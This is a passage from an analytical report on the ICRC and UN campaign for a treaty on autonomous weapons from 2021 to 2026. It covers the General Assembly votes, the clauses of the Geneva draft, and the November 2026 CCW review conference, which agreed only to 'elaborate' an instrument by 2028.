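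Gisel's 2025 remarks about older treaties also matter for a new one. Six states had announced that they would withdraw from or suspend the convention banning anti-personnel mines, and Lithuania had already left the convention on cluster munitions. Gisel asked whether the Geneva Conventions would be next. The ICRC has long pointed to the mine ban as proof that such treaties work. According to the working paper, mines killed or injured an estimated 24,000 people a year in the late 1980s, and annual casualties fell by more than 75 percent from their peak in the late 1990s.

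The withdrawals make it harder to use the mine ban as a model. Cox complained that the ban does not bind states that stayed out. Now some that had joined were leaving because they felt threatened, and they might do the same with a treaty on autonomous weapons. The ICRC answers that humanitarian law exists for times of armed conflict, so governments that think they can afford to follow it only in peacetime have misunderstood its purpose. The argument is legally sound, but governments that feel threatened can still leave a treaty that allows withdrawal.

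In a June 2026 advocacy paper, the ICRC asked states to reaffirm the urgency of starting negotiations, including through a First Committee resolution, before the CCW's review conference in November. The ICRC (2026) submitted another working paper at the start of October, and Gisel addressed the Committee again that month (ICRC, *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee*, 2026). The review conference did not agree on the clear and immediate negotiating mandate that the ICRC (2026) had wanted.

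### Agreement with the ICRC, and influence by it

In October 2022, the month of Gisel's first speech, 70 states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly. The following March, the ICRC (2023) cited the statement as one of several signs of increasing international attention. In a 2023 speech in Luxembourg, the ICRC's president described it as political mobilisation "along similar lines" to the ICRC's own call. She also mentioned the Belén Communiqué, which 33 Latin American and Caribbean states had endorsed that February.

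Support had also grown for what diplomats call the two-tier approach of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting all others. The ICRC's *Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2022), a progress report to the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, describes growing support for this approach "in line with the ICRC's recommendations". By October 2023 the Group of Governmental Experts had set out its own structure of prohibitions and restrictions. The Group works by consensus, so even governments that oppose a treaty had accepted this structure, though only in a non-binding form.

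The ICRC's own descriptions show that states agreed with it, but don't establish that it persuaded them. It may have influenced them, since support for the two-tier approach was growing in the months after the ICRC recommended it, and a neutral organisation with a recognised role in developing the law can make a proposal easier for governments to adopt. The ICRC's comment on the General Assembly's 2023 resolution, which 164 states supported, also shows only agreement. The ICRC wrote that this "mirrored" the joint appeal, but it reported that states stressed the urgent need to act, which is less than the appeal's call for a treaty by 2026.

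The idea of combining bans with regulations could plausibly have come from other sources. Earlier weapons treaties had already banned some versions of a technology and left others legal. Article 36 saw a similar combination in an opinion from the French defence ministry's ethics committee, and campaigners were pressing governments at the same time. Showing that the ICRC had influence would require more specific evidence, such as a government that changed its position and gave the ICRC's recommendation as the reason.

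The 42 states of 2025 committed themselves to more than the 70 states of 2022 did, saying they were ready to negotiate from a particular draft. The smaller number is therefore not a sign of falling support.

The two-tier structure had spread widely, but the Group's draft still lacked one of the two bans that the ICRC had proposed to the First Committee in 2021, the ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. In August 2026, before the Group's final session, the ICRC (2026) was still asking states to add that ban, along with a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

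## What did the ICRC and the UN ask for by 2026, and what happened?

The parties to the CCW hold a review conference about every five years to decide what the convention will take up next. In October 2021 the ICRC described the one due that December as decisive for autonomous weapons. The parties could not agree to negotiate. Instead, they gave the Group of Governmental Experts ten more days of meetings in 2022, with instructions to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". These could include a protocol, but the Group did not have to draft one. Negotiations had still not begun in the autumn of 2023.

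### The appeal of October 2023

On 5 October 2023, ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric and UN Secretary-General António Guterres jointly appealed to world leaders to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument and conclude them by 2026.

The instrument they proposed was close to the ICRC's 2021 recommendations. It would prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and machines with the power to take lives without human involvement, and it would limit all other autonomous weapons much as the ICRC had suggested. The 2026 deadline came from Guterres, who had proposed it in a policy brief on peace and security that July. The ICRC's 2021 recommendations had no date.

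Some of the reasons were also familiar from 2021, such as the disagreement among states about what existing law requires. Spoljaric and Guterres called the autonomous targeting of people a moral line that humanity must not cross. Other reasons were more about international security. Governments may be readier to start a war if they believe that autonomous weapons reduce the risk to their own soldiers and to civilians. The weapons could also spread quickly and escalate conflicts, and AI and robotics were becoming easier to obtain.

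Three years is a short time for a new treaty, but governments negotiated the ban on anti-personnel mines in little more than a year after moving the talks out of the CCW. Spoljaric and Guterres did not specify a forum for negotiating the treaty on autonomous weapons.

### Large majorities in New York

The General Assembly took up the subject within weeks, in its first resolution on autonomous weapons. The civil-society project CADE reported in *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* that 164 states voted for it in the First Committee. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, and the eight abstentions included China, Israel, Iran and Türkiye. The Assembly passed another resolution on the subject each year until at least 2025.

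| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour |
| 2024 | 161 in favour | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

The full Assembly's voting figures for 2024 come from the United Nations, which lists Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the three opponents. The 2025 figures are in the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). At the 2026 session, 163 states supported another resolution, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

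Support has been large and fairly stable since 2023. The vote totals have probably varied more because of attendance than because states changed their minds. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a forum post, attributes the rise between the two votes of 2024 to five states, including Botswana and Grenada, that voted in favour only in the full Assembly.

But the Assembly asked for much less in its resolutions than the ICRC and the Secretary-General had in their appeal. In the first, it requested a report from the Secretary-General on governments' views and invited the ICRC and others to contribute. The ICRC sent its submission in March 2024, repeating its 2021 recommendations. The second resolution led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. In the third, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*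 (2025), the Assembly called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". States also expressed concern about an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict, both among the reasons for the joint appeal. A government could vote for all three resolutions without accepting that negotiations should end, or even begin, by 2026.

### The Geneva draft, clause by clause

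The drafting took place in Geneva. In November 2023 the CCW's parties gave the Group of Governmental Experts a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the instrument would be binding. By July 2026 the chair's rolling text had become part of a draft report, with the elements in paragraphs 25 to 46.

The Group's final session was due to run from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Shortly before it, the ICRC set out which clauses it wanted to keep and what it wanted to add. The comparison below comes from the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

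| Subject | Draft report of July 2026 | What the ICRC asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Paragraph 25 describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system | Keep it, and do not narrow it |
| Unpredictable weapons | Paragraph 32 prohibits use where the effects of an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires; paragraph 39(c) requires predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Keep both |
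| Human control | Paragraph 36 requires human judgement and control, with practical measures in four subparagraphs | Keep all the detail |
| Testing | Paragraphs 38 and 39 require testing and evaluation, including in realistic and variable conditions | Keep it |
| Weapons that target people | No prohibition | Insert one as paragraph 35 bis |
| Permitted targets | No limit to military objectives by nature | Insert one as paragraph 36(b) bis |

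The clause on unpredictable weapons resembles the first ban the ICRC recommended in 2021 but is more modest. The ICRC had wanted to prohibit a class of weapon, whether its unpredictability came from its design or its use. Paragraph 32 covers use, and its standard is what IHL already requires. The ICRC describes paragraphs 32 and 39(c) as a way to implement the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. That probably made the clause more acceptable to governments that consider existing law sufficient.

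The second ban was missing entirely. The ICRC's proposed paragraph would prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The phrase closely follows the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The rest of the paragraph extends the ban to any weapon with a target profile that represents people, such as a drone whose software recognises human figures.

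The ICRC wanted this ban because the weapons endanger civilians and soldiers who are hors de combat, and because they might spread beyond the battlefield. Police and security services might adopt them, although human rights law allows these services to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups, criminals and terrorists might also obtain them.

The rolling text included the limit to military objectives by nature in May and December 2025, but the limit was gone by July 2026. Without it, the draft would not rule out autonomous attacks on objects whose status can change, such as a civilian bus temporarily carrying soldiers.

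These two insertions covered only part of the ICRC's position. Its 2025 position paper also requires that armed forces use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, but the working paper has no such clause. The ICRC may have thought a short list had a better chance, particularly since one of the two items had been in the chair's text only months before.

### Why the ICRC accepted an incomplete draft

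The ICRC said the two omissions "significantly undermine" the draft's effectiveness, but it also called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for starting negotiations. These judgements are compatible because states could add the missing provisions during the negotiations. The ICRC insisted that any treaty would need them.

Timing was another reason, because the Group's mandate was ending. The ICRC warned that the understandings and compromises achieved since 2024 "must not be lost". Under the consensus rule, a dispute over additions could have left the review conference with no agreed text. An agreed but incomplete report could at least serve as the basis for a mandate to negotiate in 2027.

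The approach risked letting governments that disliked the missing provisions cite the ICRC's own words as evidence that the draft was good enough without them. In practice, the more immediate danger was that they would weaken the draft itself. On 5 September, a day late, 128 countries agreed on a text, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who writes for a newsletter published by the advocacy group Lex International, calls the text "heavily watered-down" and blames the two countries. If he is right, the ICRC failed to preserve even the baseline it had defended in August, and it probably didn't gain its two additions.

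### The renewed appeal

Spoljaric and Guterres had repeated their appeal on 25 August 2026, a few days before that session. They gave the warning about a moral red line that The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) also quotes, and added that future generations would ask whether leaders had acted while they could still set limits.

In 2023, the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General asked states to finish a treaty by 2026. By August 2026 that deadline was out of reach, so they asked states only to decide that November to begin negotiating one, and described the CCW's review conference as the "clearest path available". In June, the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) had already presented the conference as a chance to launch negotiations on a new protocol.

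On 12 November, four days before the conference opened, the ICRC (2026) published a statement by Spoljaric urging states to ensure that "the future of warfare is not handed over to machines". The next day, the ICRC (2026) published its recommendations for the meeting. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the ICRC wanted states to draft binding rules within a year, and Guterres and Pope Leo supported this.

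### Five days and a night in Geneva

Russia objected to the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) cites Politico's reporting that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that the other delegations continued informally to get round its veto. In a video message, Guterres asked delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen (2026) in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

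A clear majority did support negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states preferred the one-year deadline that the ICRC wanted. Løvold describes how the wording changed as the week went on:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as a possible replacement for "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol" |
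| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

By Friday evening the talks had passed their deadline and negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). They announced the result at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. States will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The decision does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding.

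Løvold campaigns for a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him in the corridors, but his account of the outcome agrees with those of NPR and Politico.

The last change before the deal removed the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which especially hurt the ICRC's cause. The phrase summarises the two-tier approach, and Guterres had explicitly asked for it that week. The final mandate does not exclude that approach, but supporters will have to argue for it again.

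### Russia, the United States and the others

Russia had the most influence on the final wording. Its head of delegation reportedly said the delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold reports that in the small hours of Saturday, Russia objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".

The United States opened by proposing five years of discussion on optional guidelines. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the treaty banning cluster munitions, dismissed this and said states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises the Guardian reporting that included her comments.

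Observers disagree about how much of the blame the United States deserves. Løvold names it alongside Russia in his title and says both got the process they wanted. The diplomats in the Guardian's report accused Russia of filibustering and bad faith but credited the Americans with seeking consensus. Both accounts can be true, since the Americans could work for an agreement and still want it to be non-binding.

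A change in Russia's position alone would not have been enough. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which wanted a treaty, made concessions in the last hours because they feared the talks would produce nothing.

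### Did states agree to draw up rules or not?

The Jerusalem Post's headline, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, makes the result look like a success for the ICRC, while the Associated Press headline, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), stresses the lack of a firm commitment. The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument.

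The ICRC's criticism applies to the final decision, even though its statement is dated 20 November, the day before the deal. The ICRC revised the statement around midday on 21 November, about eight hours after the announcement, and NPR also reports that the ICRC regretted the compromise as soon as it emerged.

It is also consistent with the more hopeful headlines. States did agree to work on an instrument, which goes slightly further than before. They asked the Group for "possible measures" in 2021 and "a set of elements of an instrument" in 2023, but now they want the instrument itself. "Elaborate" can even mean drafting a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee, on a Russian proposal, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention five years later.

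That earlier mandate, however, specified a convention. The Geneva mandate leaves the legal status open, so it is not clear in the ICRC's sense. It is also not immediate, because the experts have until 2028 to report, while the ICRC wanted the rules themselves within a year. Because Russia refused the word "negotiation", governments that want only guidelines can say they never agreed to negotiate a treaty. The deadline in the 2023 appeal will pass without a treaty or formal negotiations on one.

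On 24 November, three days after the deal, Spoljaric spoke at a high-level UN Security Council debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Her message, as the title of the ICRC (2026) statement puts it, was that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control". Russia and the United States are permanent members of the Council.
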